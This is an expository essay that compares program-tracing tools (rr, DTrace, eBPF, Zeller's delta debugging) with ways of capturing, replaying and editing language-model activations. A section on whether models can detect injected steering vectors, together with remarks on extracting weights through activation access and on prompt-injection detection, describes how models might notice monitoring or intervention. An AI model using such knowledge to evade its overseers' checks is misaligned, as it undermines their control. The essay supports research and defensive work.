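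The main attraction of replay for users is running a program backwards. A processor can't undo an instruction such as `MOV AL, 61h`, which overwrites whatever AL held before. But a debugger that can replay a run exactly can go back one step by returning to an earlier checkpoint and running forward to the instruction before the current one. rr creates checkpoints by having the kernel duplicate the process, which usually takes less than ten milliseconds because the two copies share memory until one changes it.

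Replay in rr makes watchpoints much more useful. Suppose a programmer finds a wrong value in a variable long after it was written. With an ordinary debugger, they have to restart the program, set a watchpoint and hope that the fault recurs. In rr, they can set the watchpoint immediately and run backwards to the last write. The variable will be at the same address because replay preserves memory layout.

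For four of the five workloads that O'Callahan and colleagues tested, recording took 1.49 to 1.79 times as long as a normal run. Replay took 0.72 to 1.56 times as long, and was fastest for a job that copied files, because replay skipped most of the work. Recording the fifth workload, a large software build, took 7.85 times as long. The build normally runs eight jobs in parallel, and confining it to a single core slowed it by a factor of 3.4 even without recording. It also started 2,430 processes, most of them too short-lived to benefit from rr's optimisations.

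The logs are small. A set of Firefox tests produced 0.79 MB per second after compression, compared with the 16 GB per second estimated above for a full trace. The Firefox tests also show why rr doesn't use dynamic binary instrumentation. Bruening's 2004 thesis on DynamoRIO, *Efficient, transparent, and comprehensive runtime code manipulation*, reports an overhead of zero to thirty percent, but on these tests DynamoRIO made the browser 14 times slower without recording anything. O'Callahan and colleagues suspect the cause was JavaScript, which Firefox compiles into new machine code at run time.

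rr does borrow one trick from function hooking. Stopping the program at each system call through ptrace costs four switches between processes, and with that method the file-copying job ran 24.5 times slower. So rr overwrites common system call instructions with a jump to its own code, which makes the call and logs the result inside the program. Together with a way of saving file contents without copying them, this brought the figure down to 1.49.

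Recording has a probe effect of its own. Some bugs appear only when threads run at the same moment on different cores, and rr can prevent these bugs from appearing. Its "chaos mode" switches between threads more erratically, which brings many of them back.

rr also blocks programs from using the graphics processor (GPU) directly, because a GPU can write to the program's memory at times that rr doesn't control. That rules out recording a neural network that runs on a GPU in the normal way. Fortunately, researchers hardly need rr for that.

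### The size of an activation cache

An activation cache, such as the one that `run_with_cache` in TransformerLens returns, is the network's version of a full trace. The memory it takes follows from the shape of the model. For a prompt of 1,000 tokens, GPT-2 small, with its 4-byte numbers, compares with a model of 80 layers that uses 2-byte numbers as follows:

| | GPT-2 small (12 layers, width 768, 12 heads) | Larger model (80 layers, width 8,192, 64 heads) |
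|---|---|---|
| One residual-stream vector per layer and token | 12 × 1,000 × 768 × 4 bytes = 37 MB | 80 × 1,000 × 8,192 × 2 bytes = 1.3 GB |
| All attention patterns | 12 × 12 × 1,000 × 1,000 × 4 bytes = 576 MB | 80 × 64 × 1,000 × 1,000 × 2 bytes = 10.2 GB |

A head's attention pattern is its table of weights A_ij, one for each pair of tokens. GPT-2 small's attention patterns take up more memory than its parameters, which come to about 500 MB.

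Patterns grow with the square of the prompt's length, while the residual stream grows in proportion to it. The two are equal when the number of tokens is the width divided by the number of heads, which is 64 tokens for GPT-2 small and 128 for the larger model. With 10,000 tokens, the larger model's residual stream takes 13 GB and its patterns take about a terabyte. (Nearly half of each pattern consists of zeros, because a position can't draw on later ones, but leaving them out would only halve the total.)

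A complete cache also includes queries, keys, values and MLP activations. In *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale*, Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues (2026) attached hooks at 482 places in LLaMA-3.3-70B, which has the same dimensions as the larger model in the table. Each hook captures a vector as wide as the residual stream, so saving them all for 1,000 tokens would take 7.9 GB.

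Pettyjohn and colleagues needed more memory to analyse the activations than to store them. For each of 482 places in the model, they trained a small decoder, known as a lens, to predict the model's next token from the activations there. LLaMA's vocabulary has about 128,000 items, so a full set of scores is some 16 times larger than the vector it comes from, and scores for all 482 places would need over 120 GB per 1,000 tokens. Pettyjohn and colleagues saved memory by scoring only part of the vocabulary. On GPT-2 small, training on the model's 256 most likely tokens cut peak memory from 16.3 GB to 4.7 GB but made the lenses somewhat less accurate. Memcheck's analysis data can also be large, since its records about a program can be as complicated as the program's own data.

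However, caching takes little extra time. Pin and Valgrind slow programs down because they add work to individual instructions. A forward hook runs once per tensor, and in the larger model a single call can save 1,000 × 8,192 numbers, or about eight million. Copying 1.3 GB within the memory of a current data-centre GPU takes around a millisecond. Moving the data off the GPU takes longer, and saving attention patterns requires the slower, step-by-step attention routine.

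### Keeping less and recomputing more

The simplest way to save memory is to cache only chosen hook points, using the `names_filter` argument of `run_with_cache`. Keeping the larger model's residual stream after one layer, rather than all 80, reduces the cache from 1.3 GB to 16 MB. Keeping only the last token's vector from that layer reduces it to 16 KB.

A researcher who filters has to know in advance what they will need, which recording was supposed to make unnecessary. They can avoid this by recomputing activations from a saved residual stream. The stream between two layers works like one of rr's checkpoints, because the later layers take no other input from the earlier ones. For example, a researcher who has saved the stream entering layer 41 can recover all 64 of that layer's attention patterns by running its attention again, which takes at most roughly an eightieth of the compute of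 a full forward pass.

Spacing checkpoints further apart saves storage but means more recomputation. Saving the residual stream after every tenth layer takes 131 MB, and recovering any other activation requires running at most ten layers. A researcher can also save only the prompt, which takes a few kilobytes, and rerun the whole model whenever they need an activation.

Rerunning the model can take less time than reading saved activations from disk. A forward pass takes roughly two arithmetic operations per weight per token, so running 1,000 tokens through 70 billion weights takes about 1.4 × 10^14 operations. GPUs that can hold the model typically do this in under a second, while reading the 11.5 GB in the table back from a fast disk would take a couple of seconds. For large collections of text, storage is the main obstacle, because the residual stream after a single layer takes up 16 TB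 for a billion tokens.

### Why a forward pass is easy to replay

rr needs so much machinery because a program's behaviour depends on files, clocks, networks and the timing of threads. The mathematics of a forward pass involves none of these. The weights are fixed, the prompt is fixed, and together they determine every activation. The log that a replay needs is the prompt and a note of which model it went into.

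The sequence of operations in a standard transformer is also known before it runs, so the size of an activation cache can be calculated in advance by the multiplication above. The length of a program's trace depends on how often its loops repeat, and generally can't be known without running the program. Points in a transformer run are also easier to identify. rr needs a branch count, the registers and part of the stack to identify a point in a run, while "the residual stream after layer 5, at position 7" identifies exactly one vector in every run that has at least eight tokens.

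Going backwards through a run needs no special method either. The cache keeps a copy of the residual stream from each layer, even if the GPU overwrites the original during the computation, and a researcher can read these copies in any order.

### Where exact replay fails

When a model generates text, the program running it usually adds randomness deliberately by sampling each new token according to the model's probabilities, so the same prompt can lead to different answers. Researchers can handle this as rr does, by logging the unpredictable part and recomputing the rest. They save the sampled tokens and later feed the prompt and answer together through the model in one forward pass. Each position's activations depend only on that position and earlier ones, so this pass reproduces the activations the model had while generating, apart from rounding differences.

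Computers store most of these numbers with a limited number of digits, so rounding can make the result of a sum depend on the order of the additions. In Python, (0.1 + 1e20) − 1e20 gives 0 because 0.1 + 1e20 rounds to 1e20, while 0.1 + (1e20 − 1e20) gives 0.1.

In a typical forward pass, the order in which a GPU adds up numbers does not depend on which core finishes first. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) therefore argues that a common explanation for varying outputs, that cores finish in an unpredictable order and so change the order of addition, is mostly wrong for forward passes. Multiplying the same two matrices on a GPU a thousand times gave results that were identical down to the last bit.

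Thinking Machines identifies batching as the cause. A server processes several users' requests together, and the number varies with how busy it is. The way GPU routines divide up their sums depends partly on the size of the batch. In a large batch, each core might add up a whole row of numbers by itself, while in a small one, several cores might share a row and combine their subtotals, which rounds differently. The server would give the same outputs for exactly the same set of requests, but no user controls what the others send.

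Thinking Machines tested this by asking Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times. Sampling was off, so the program always took the likeliest token. The model still produced 80 different answers. All 1,000 agreed for the first 102 tokens, up to Feynman's date of birth, and then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". After Thinking Machines rewrote the routines so that the batch size didn't affect the order of addition, all 1,000 answers were the same. In a speed test on a smaller model, the rewritten routines took 42 seconds for a job that normally took 26.

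*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the number and type of GPUs can change a model's answers as well. The problem is worst for models that write out long reasoning, where an early rounding difference can change all the text that follows.

If a researcher with their own copy of a model keeps the hardware, software and batch the same, a repeated run should match the original exactly. It's easy to change one of these by accident. For example, a model generates an answer one token at a time, but feeding the finished answer back through it processes many tokens in one pass, and attention routines often divide up their sums differently in the two cases. Switching to step-by-step attention to record the attention patterns also changes the rounding, which is a small probe effect. The differences are usually tiny, and they matter most when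 two tokens are almost tied.

Mixture-of-experts models can turn a tiny difference into a large one. A component called the router picks the MLP blocks, or experts, with the highest scores for each token. If two experts nearly tie for the last place, a rounding error can change which one runs, and later activations may then differ by much more than that error. Some implementations also limit how many tokens an expert accepts from each batch, so one user's tokens can displace another's. A faithful replay requires logging the router's choices in the first run and imposing them on the second. Qwen3-235B is a mixture-of-experts model, but the Feynman experiment doesn't separate the effect of routing from that of ordinary near-ties between tokens.

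Agents reintroduce the difficulties that rr was built to handle. An agent is a language model that uses software tools, for example to search the web, read a file or run code, and chooses its next step based on the results. Its weights are fixed, but much of its input arrives during the run, and the same search may return different results the next day. Researchers can draw rr's boundary here too, around the model and the program that calls it. If that program logs the text each tool returned and the tokens the model generated, a researcher can recompute the activations at any step without rerunning any tools.

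The log covers only the run that took place, which limits experiments more than inspection. Within one forward pass, a researcher can overwrite an activation at layer 5 and let the model compute the consequences, because the later layers have everything they need. But if the same change makes an agent search for something else, the log has no results for that search and the replay can't continue. When a program under rr shares memory with a process outside the recording, O'Callahan and colleagues suggest extending the recording to include that process. For an agent, this would mean using a simulated environment that researchers can reset and run again, with its own files and saved copies of the web pages the agent might visit. That's feasible for a coding task in a closed container, but much harder for an agent that deals with live websites or other people.

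## Tracing a system while it serves users

Pin and rr suit a run that the investigator controls, because nobody else is waiting for it to finish. The operators of a server with people logged in can't pause the program to inspect it or let it run several times slower. They often can't reproduce a fault elsewhere either, since it may depend on what those users are doing. Operators of a language model that serves the public face the same constraints.

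### DTrace

Engineers at Sun Microsystems built DTrace to trace systems while they serve users. In *Dynamic Instrumentation of Production Systems*, Cantrill, Shapiro and Leventhal (2004) required that a tracer on a live server add no overhead when not in use, and that a mistake by the person using it never bring the system down.

DTrace attaches to a running system at named places called probes. Kernel modules called providers find these places and list each one under a name with four parts: the provider, the module, the function and the event. Users write short scripts in a language called D. This one examines sshd, the program that handles remote logins:

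```
syscall::write:entry
/execname == "sshd"/
{ @sizes[arg0] = quantize(arg2); }
```

The first line selects the start of every `write` system call, which programs use to send data to a file or network connection. Its blank module field matches any module. The second line is a predicate, a condition that makes DTrace skip calls from other programs before copying any data. The third groups the writes to each file or connection by size, into ranges that are each twice as wide as the last. In Cantrill and colleagues' example, one connection had 226 writes, 199 of them between 1,024 and 2,047 bytes.

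DTrace doesn't store the 226 sizes. It updates a table of totals as the calls happen, which Cantrill and colleagues call aggregation. They allow any function f for which

f(f(X) ∪ f(Y)) = f(X ∪ Y)

so that each processor can keep its own partial result and DTrace can combine them at the end. The maximum has this property, but the median doesn't. The medians of {1, 2, 9} and {3, 4, 5} are 2 and 4, and the median of those is 3, while the median of all six numbers is 3.5.

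A predicate is useful only if the script can determine immediately whether an event matters. Someone investigating an occasional failure wants the steps leading up to it, but can't know that a call will fail until it does. DTrace handles this with speculative tracing, which writes events to a temporary buffer that the script later keeps or discards. One example script traces every kernel function that runs during an `ioctl`, a system call for controlling devices, and keeps the record only if the call returns an error. It matched 27,778 probes and recorded a failing call from the program that obtains the machine's network address.

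### Why an inactive probe costs nothing

Listing a probe doesn't change any code. The provider patches the running system only when somebody enables the probe.

On x86, the patch at the start of a kernel function is a trap, much like a breakpoint. DTrace leaves the trap in place and emulates the instruction it replaced in software. A debugger instead briefly restores the original instruction to run it, and in that time another thread can run the function without hitting the trap.

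Developers can also declare probes in the source code. The usual method compiles in a check of whether tracing is on, which executes a load, a comparison and a jump every time, even when tracing is off. DTrace instead uses a call to a function that doesn't exist. The kernel's linker replaces the call with an instruction that does nothing and records its location, and enabling the probe overwrites that instruction with a real call. Cantrill and colleagues added more than 150 of these probes to the Solaris kernel and couldn't measure any slowdown.

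An active probe's script can read almost anything but can write only to its own variables and buffers. It can't write to kernel memory or change a register, because the rest of the kernel relies on those values and one wrong write could crash the machine for everyone. Users with sufficient privilege can run a few "destructive" actions, such as stopping a process, but these can be disabled entirely.

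The kernel also checks each script before accepting it. D compiles to instructions for a simple virtual machine, and every jump must go forwards, which rules out loops and so guarantees that the script finishes. Some errors, such as division by zero or a read from an invalid address, show up only when the script runs. The virtual machine catches them, abandons the action and reports the error to the user.

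### Choosing what not to trace

Even a small Solaris system had about 30,000 probes in the kernel alone. Cantrill and colleagues remark that with so many probes, the hard part soon becomes working out what not to trace.

More than 25,000 of those probes mark the entry to or return from a kernel function. They cover nearly every function without anyone planning for it, but a user has to know the kernel's source code to pick the right one. Declared probes are much rarer and have names that describe events. To see when one thread wakes another, a user can enable the declared probe `wakeup` without knowing that the kernel does this in the function `sleepq_unlink()`.

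The `wakeup` probe helped explain why a Sun server in Colorado was often sluggish for its 170 or so users. A standard monitor showed that the server's processors were interrupting each other unusually often. One script counted the interruptions by program and found that nearly all those from applications came from the X servers, which draw users' screens. Further scripts showed that some X servers were constantly allocating and releasing memory for images. The last script counted how often an X server woke each program just after allocating memory. A stock ticker was woken 6,399 times, and the next program 549 times.

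Six copies of the ticker were each creating and destroying a drawing object a hundred times a second. Stopping the copies cut the interruptions by 64%. The ticker did very little work itself, so an engineer who attached a debugger to it would probably have seen nothing wrong.

The widely used relative of DTrace today is eBPF, which is part of Linux. Its users also write small programs that the kernel checks before running. The checker, called the verifier, follows the paths a program could take and rejects it if any of them might read forbidden memory or never end. (Newer versions accept loops that the verifier can show will finish.) An eBPF program can attach to almost any kernel function or to a smaller set of declared tracepoints, and it can keep running totals in tables called maps. bpftrace, a scripting language for eBPF that borrows heavily from D, can count writes by program in one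 line:

```
tracepoint:syscalls:sys_enter_write { @[comm] = count(); }
```

eBPF is less strict than DTrace about changing the system. Operators also use it to drop or redirect network packets, so a program that passes the verifier can't crash the kernel, barring bugs in the verifier, but it can certainly alter what the machine does.

### Hooks inside a serving engine

Like DTrace's function probes, the hook points in TransformerLens cover nearly everything, but their names identify only places. The closest thing to a declared probe is a small classifier trained to detect one property from the activations at one place. Interpretability researchers also call this a probe, but this section calls it a classifier to avoid confusion.

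Aggregation is easy to apply to activations. A server that generates 10,000 tokens a second with the 80-layer model from the previous section produces about 13 GB of residual-stream vectors every second. A classifier that turns one layer's vector into a single score for each token produces only 40 KB a second. Computing the average activation at one layer over a billion tokens requires storing only a running sum and a count, which take up about 33 KB, instead of 16 TB of vectors. An operator could also imitate speculative tracing by holding a conversation's activations in memory and saving them only if the model later does something harmful.

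Fast serving software doesn't run ordinary hooks. In PyTorch's normal "eager" mode, Python sends the GPU one operation at a time. Generating a token involves many small operations, and sending them can take longer than computing them. Serving engines therefore record the sequence of operations once, as a CUDA graph, and have the GPU replay it for each token. A PyTorch hook is a Python function, and Python doesn't run during the replay.

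vLLM is a popular open-source serving engine. Ko, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *vLLM Hook v1*, describe a plug-in for it that puts the capturing operation inside the CUDA graph. On each replay, the GPU copies the chosen activations into buffers set aside for them, and code outside the graph empties the buffers afterwards. The plug-in can still install PyTorch hooks, but they work only in eager mode.

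A configuration file lists what to capture. One example, for detecting prompt injection (text that tries to override the operator's instructions), lists 41 attention heads in Granite 3.1, an 8-billion-parameter model from IBM. The plug-in saves the queries and keys of those heads and later recomputes the attention weights from them. It then measures how much of the heads' attention goes to the operator's instructions and to the user's text. A low share for the instructions suggests an attack.

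Requests from many users share a batch, but each request can carry its own settings. The plug-in can therefore capture one user's activations and skip the rest, much as a predicate would. Ko and colleagues describe the slowdown in text generation as small, but advise hooking as few places as possible because heavy capture can make the engine too slow to be useful.

Unlike DTrace, vLLM Hook lets users write values as well as read them. It can add a vector to the residual stream while the model generates, a technique called activation steering, and each request can use a different vector. This is much less dangerous than writing to kernel memory, because a badly chosen vector can ruin the answer to its own request but doesn't crash the program around the model or affect other users' requests.

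### Sending the experiment to the model

Many researchers can't afford to run a large model. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus et al., 2024) surveyed 184 interpretability papers. Of those published since February 2023, 60.6% studied models that scored below 40% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing gets 25%. Much better models were available to download by then, but the largest need several machines just to hold their weights.

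Their remedy combines NDIF, a shared service that keeps large open-weight models loaded, with NNsight, a Python library that sends experiments to it. In the following example, `lm` is Llama-3.1-8B and `mlp` is the part of an MLP layer that takes the neurons' values as input.

```
with lm.trace("The truth is the", remote=True):
    mlp.input[:, -1, [394, 5490, 8929]] = 10
    out = lm.output.save()
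```

The second line sets three neurons to 10 at the last token, which makes the model complete the sentence with something like "lie" instead of "truth". NNsight collects these lines into a graph instead of running them immediately. At the end of the block, it sends the graph to the server, which runs it together with the model.

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues describe both the model and the experiment as graphs with two kinds of node, values and operations. Write v and a for a value and an operation in the model, and v′ and a′ for those in the experiment. Two kinds of edge join the graphs:

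- A getter edge (v, a′) passes a value from the model to an operation in the experiment.
- A setter edge (v′, a) passes a value from the experiment to an operation in the model.

To keep the combined graph acyclic, for any getter (v, a′) and setter (v′, a) in an intervention, there must be no path from a to v, and none from v′ to a′. An experiment can copy the output of layer 5 into layer 10, because the model computes layer 5 first. It can't copy the output of layer 10 into layer 5 in the same forward pass, because each output would depend on the other, so that experiment needs two passes.

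DTrace bans backward jumps for a similar reason, to ensure that whatever a user submits will finish. NDIF also accepts only whitelisted operations and gives experiments no direct access to the weights, so that several researchers can safely share one copy of a model. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues contrast this with Garçon, an internal Anthropic tool that lets researchers run arbitrary code on a model, so each researcher needs a separate copy.

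Building the graph takes little time. On Llama-3.1-8B with a batch of 32 prompts, activation patching took 0.335 seconds with NNsight, 0.332 with TransformerLens and 0.352 with baukit, another library based on hooks. Loading the model took 20.6 seconds with TransformerLens and 6.0 with NNsight, probably because TransformerLens at the time converted the weights to its own format. Running the experiment on the server avoided loading the weights but added a communication delay that was roughly the same for all model sizes. In tests on models of up to 66 billion parameters, the server was the faster option from 3 billion upwards.

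The server can also compute the final score, which greatly reduces traffic because a difference between two logits is only a few bytes. Petals, an earlier system, sends activations to the researcher's computer for editing and then back again. One layer's residual stream for 1,000 tokens of the 80-layer model is 16 MB, which takes about a quarter of a second each way on the 60 MB/s connection used in the comparison.

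### Whether a model can tell

A debugger changes a program's timing, and some programs check for a debugger and behave differently if they find one. A hook that only reads activations doesn't change the values a model computes, apart from the small rounding effects described earlier, so the model's answer can't reveal the hook. But a hook that writes to activations changes the input to every later layer, and in 2025 and 2026 several groups tested whether models can report such changes.

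Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, told Claude models that a researcher might inject a "thought" into their activations, and asked whether they detected one. To make a vector for "bread", for example, Lindsey recorded the activations for "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for other words. A trial counted as a success only if the model said yes before writing the word, and then named the concept. Without the requirement to say yes first, a model could notice that it kept mentioning bread and infer that bread was the injected thought.

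An injected vector might make a model more likely to say yes whatever the question. Lindsey tested for this with unrelated questions whose answer is normally no, and found no increase in yes answers. However, *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) reports this bias in smaller open models. One way to avoid it is to ask the model where the change is instead of whether there is one.

Three groups did this with open-weight models:

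- Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026), in *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, showed a model two sentences and disturbed the activations of one, either by setting random entries to zero (dropout) or by adding random noise.
- Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, added a concept vector at one of ten tokens, or at none, and let the model answer with a position or "none".
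- Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, added a vector four times as long as a typical activation to one of nine sentences.

In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara (2026) went back to asking whether anything had changed, and compared the answers with those from sham runs that altered nothing. In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) trained models to report injected concepts, then tested them on concepts outside the training set.

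| Study | Models | Result on altered runs | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey | Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | About 20% detected and named, at the best layer and strength | No false reports in 100 unaltered trials |
| Fornasiere and colleagues | Eight, 8 to 36 billion parameters | About 80% or more located at sufficient strength, 100% for most models | 50% by chance |
| Zou and colleagues | Three, 4 to 12 billion | 44% to 66% located, depending on the model | 10% by chance; "none" on 63% to 89% of unaltered runs |
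| Rubin and colleagues | OLMo 3 32B, before post-training | 89.6% located | 11.1% by chance |
| Ferrara | Eight, 0.5 to 15 billion | AUROC of 0.5007 | 0.5 by chance |
| Fonseca Rivera and Africa | Qwen 2.5 32B, after training | 95.5% detected, 71.2% named | 7.9% detected before training; no false reports after it |

AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen altered run gets a higher detection score than a randomly chosen sham run, so Ferrara's models did no better than guessing.

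Some of the high figures come from favourable settings. Zou and colleagues kept only the 300 concepts that each model located best in a calibration round. Rubin and colleagues chose their setting after trying many. Accuracy fell from 89.6% to 37.7% when they injected the vector at layer 6 instead of layer 0.

Ferrara's result may be unusually low for a different reason. One of the models, Qwen2.5-7B, gave the same answer on every scorable trial, although its stated confidence differed somewhat between altered and sham runs (AUROC 0.647). Wording can greatly change such answers. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) found that a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model reported 0.3% of injections by default. After reading a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, it reported 39.9%, while false reports rose by only 0.6 percentage points.

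Post-training also affects whether a model reports an injection. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports that before post-training, Gemma3-27B claimed to detect an injection about 40% of the time, whether or not there was one. After post-training, it made no false claims but detected only 10.8% of injections at one strength. Removing the direction in its activations that drives refusals raised detection to 63.8% and false claims to 7.3%. The model had apparently learned in post-training to deny having thoughts, which hid some of what it could detect.

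None of this requires a model to inspect itself in any rich sense. Rubin and colleagues trained a linear classifier on OLMo's activations just before it answered. Early in OLMo's training, the classifier found the altered sentence 98.3% of the time, while the model's own answers were still no better than guesses. The classifier was right 37.2% of the time even on a network with random weights. A large disturbance evidently persists in the activations of later layers, and the model only has to learn to use it.

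*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) tested whether models detect an injection into their activations specifically or anything unusual. It added trials that left the activations normal but used a strange prompt telling the model that it was obsessed with some concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B often reported these as injections, and they still couldn't tell the two apart when "manipulated text" was offered as a separate answer. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) likewise found that open models can detect an anomaly but can't reliably identify it, and tend to guess common, concrete words such as "apple".

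So researchers who use steering in safety tests can't assume that a model is unable to detect changes to its activations. But a model that can report steering may still fail to resist it. Fonseca Rivera and Africa steered Qwen 2.5 32B towards wrong answers to factual questions and succeeded 21.2% of the time before the detection training and 34.8% after it. Part of the reason for the increase is that the original model often produced gibberish under strong steering, while the trained one stayed fluent and gave the wrong answer.

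### Who can attach

Anyone with a copy of a binary can run it under a debugger, and anyone with a model's weights can hook the model. Outsiders can't use DTrace on a bank's website or hook a model that a company offers only through an API, because the software runs only on its owner's servers.

Some results are hard to check because outside researchers can't access the model. Singh and colleagues couldn't repeat Lindsey's experiment directly on a model accessible only within Anthropic, so they used open-weight models. If their results differ from Lindsey's, the cause could be the models or the method.

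NDIF hosts only open-weight models, so it doesn't solve this. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues argue that companies could run a similar service, because an experiment sent as a graph would run on the company's machines, so the weights would never leave them.

Activations can reveal weights, however. If a layer computes y = Wx and its input x has 8,192 entries, 8,192 linearly independent inputs and their outputs are enough to solve for the matrix W, apart from rounding. An outsider with unrestricted getter edges could collect these pairs from a few long prompts. A company that wanted to keep its weights secret would have to limit what an experiment can return, perhaps to one logit difference per prompt. Users could then no longer download an activation cache, but they could still overwrite an activation and measure how much the output changes.

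## Swapping variables between a passing and a failing program run

A programmer who overwrites a value in a running program has to choose a replacement. Setting a variable to zero shows what the program does at zero, a value the variable may never take in practice. If the programmer has two similar runs, one that passes and one that fails, they can instead use the variable's value from the other run.

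In *Isolating Cause-Effect Chains from Computer Programs*, Zeller (2002) automated this idea. A debugger stops both runs at the same place, copies some variables from the failing run into the passing one, and lets the passing run continue. If that run now fails in the same way, the copied values caused the failure. The method needs an automated test, two comparable runs and access to the program's state, but no analysis of the code.

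Among techniques for analyzing programs, swapping variables between a passing and a failing run is the closest precedent for activation patching, in which researchers copy activations from one forward pass into another. The methods are similar, but this is not evidence that either field borrowed from the other.

### Narrowing down the difference

Two runs can differ in hundreds of variables, and trying every combination would take far too long. Zeller used an algorithm called delta debugging, which he had already applied in *Isolating Failure-Inducing Input* to the text that a program reads.

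The algorithm keeps two sets of differences. Copying the set P into the passing run leaves it working, and copying the set F makes it fail. P starts empty, F starts with every difference, and P always lies inside F. The aim is to shrink the gap between them. Each test copies some set of differences and has one of three outcomes:

- **Fail:** the original failure appears. For a crash, Zeller required the same instruction and the same chain of function calls.
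- **Pass:** the program finishes normally.
- **Unresolved:** anything else happens, such as a different crash.

The search then goes as follows:

1. Split the gap into n parts, starting with two. For each part D, test P with D added and F with D removed.
2. If P with D added fails, it becomes the new F. If F with D removed passes, it becomes the new P. Either way, only D remains in the gap, and the search restarts with two parts.
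3. Otherwise, if P with D added passes, it becomes the new P, or if F with D removed fails, it becomes the new F. The gap loses D, and the search continues with one part fewer.
4. If every test is unresolved, split the gap into twice as many parts. Stop when the parts can't get any smaller.

Suppose a program crashes when it divides by zero, and four variables differ between the passing and failing runs: `title`, `count`, `list` and `rate`. The program also exits with an error if `count` doesn't match the length of `list`.

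| Test | Copied into the passing run | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `title`, `count` | Unresolved, because `count` doesn't match `list` |
| 2 | `list`, `rate` | Unresolved, for the same reason |
| 3 | `title` | Pass |
| 4 | `count` | Unresolved |
| 5 | `list` | Unresolved |
| 6 | `rate` | Fail |

Neither half produced a clear result, so the algorithm tried smaller changes. Zeller assumes that a run closer to one of the originals is less likely to break in a new way.

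The final gap is 1-minimal, meaning that either it contains a single difference or moving any one difference out of it gives an unresolved test result. Moving several differences at once might still shrink the gap, but checking every combination would take exponentially many tests.

With k differences, the search takes at most log₂ k tests in the best case, where every test halves the number of differences remaining. In the worst case it takes k² + 3k. Zeller's proof, for an earlier version of the algorithm, assumes that every test is unresolved until each part contains one difference, which takes 2 + 4 + 8 + … + 2k = 4k tests. After that, each round removes one difference, and only on its last test, which adds 2(k − 1) + 2(k − 2) + … + 2 = k² − k tests. For 871 differences, the best case is 10 tests and the worst is 761,254.

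The result depends on how strictly the test defines the failure. Zeller fed random characters to flex, a Unix tool, until it crashed, and then shortened the input. The input shrank to 2,121 characters when any crash counted, but only to 6,749 when the crash had to come from the same chain of function calls as the original, presumably because the shorter input triggered a different crash.

The answer also depends on what P contains at the end. An early version of the Mozilla browser crashed when printing a page with the tag `<SELECT NAME="priority" MULTIPLE SIZE=7>`. Deleting characters for as long as the crash persisted took 26 tests and left `<SELECT>`. Narrowing from both sides took only 7 tests and returned the single character `<`. That character crashes the browser only in combination with the rest of the word, which both the passing and the failing input already contain.

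### Pointers and memory graphs

Zeller's main example is a crash in GCC, the GNU C compiler. Version 2.95.2 crashed when it tried to optimise a short function containing this line:

```
z[i] = z[i] * (z[0] + 1.0);
```

Delta debugging on the source text took 21 tests to show that the function compiled when `+ 1.0` was removed. Adding 1.0 to a number is valid code, so the fault had to be in the compiler. Zeller therefore made two files that differed only by `+ 1.0`, ran GCC on each, and compared the compiler's variables between the two runs.

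One of these variables, `first_loop_store_insn`, held 0x81fc4e4 in the failing run and 0x81fc4a0 in the passing one. It is a pointer, so its value is the address of other data. The failing run had stored a record at 0x81fc4e4, but the passing run did not necessarily have a matching record there. Copying the failing run's address into the passing run made the compiler crash immediately, in a way unrelated to the original bug.

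The swap has to copy the data that the pointer leads to. Zeller did this with memory graphs, which Zimmermann and Zeller introduced in *Visualizing Memory Graphs* as a way to capture a program's state. Each node is a value, and each edge is an operation that leads from one value to another, such as following a pointer or selecting a field of a record.

Suppose a linked list contains 14, 18, 20 and 22 in the passing run, and 14, 15, 18 and 22 in the failing run. All the addresses may differ, but matching the two graphs pairs up 14, 18 and 22. Two changes remain, inserting 15 and deleting 20, and the algorithm can test each separately. To insert 15, the debugger allocates new memory in the passing run, fills in the record and redirects the neighbouring pointers to it.

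Finding the largest match between two graphs can take impractically long, so for large graphs Zeller used a faster method that found a good enough match. In *Memory Indexing* (2010), Sumner and Zhang later gave corresponding memory locations the same label in every run, which makes copying values between runs more robust.

Neural networks do not have this problem, because a residual-stream vector contains no addresses. Two prompts with the same number of tokens also produce activations of the same shape at every hook point, so a researcher can copy the numbers directly from one run to the other.

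### From "+ 1.0" to the crash

Zeller's prototype, HOWCOME, controlled the compiler GCC through the debugger gdb. It stopped both runs at three points. At each point, the runs had to be at the same instruction and have the same chain of function calls, because otherwise they would have had different sets of local variables.

| Where both runs stopped | Differences | Tests | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|
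| The start of the compiler | 1 | 0 | The name of the input file |
| The function `combine_instructions` | 871 | 44 | An extra PLUS node |
| The 95th call of `if_then_else_cond` | 1,224 | 15 | A pointer that creates a cycle |

By the second stop, GCC had turned the C code into a tree in which each operation is a node. HOWCOME first copied 436 of the 871 differences into the passing run, and GCC stopped with an error message about inconsistent state. Copying the other half didn't work either. HOWCOME then tried 218 at a time, then smaller groups, and the tests began to pass. After 44 tests, one difference was left, a PLUS node, which represents the `+` in `+ 1.0`.

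At the third stop, just before the crash, about half the tests reproduced the failure, so the search was much faster. The one remaining difference was a pointer that made a node its own grandchild. This created a cycle in the tree, so a function meant to visit every node kept calling itself until the compiler crashed.

The full chain runs from `+ 1.0` in the input to the PLUS node, then to the cycle and the crash. Preventing any of the first three would have prevented this crash, so the experiment alone can't identify which of them is the bug. Zeller had to use knowledge of compilers to know that an addition should produce a PLUS node but a tree should never contain a cycle. The error therefore lay between the creation of the PLUS node and the appearance of the cycle.

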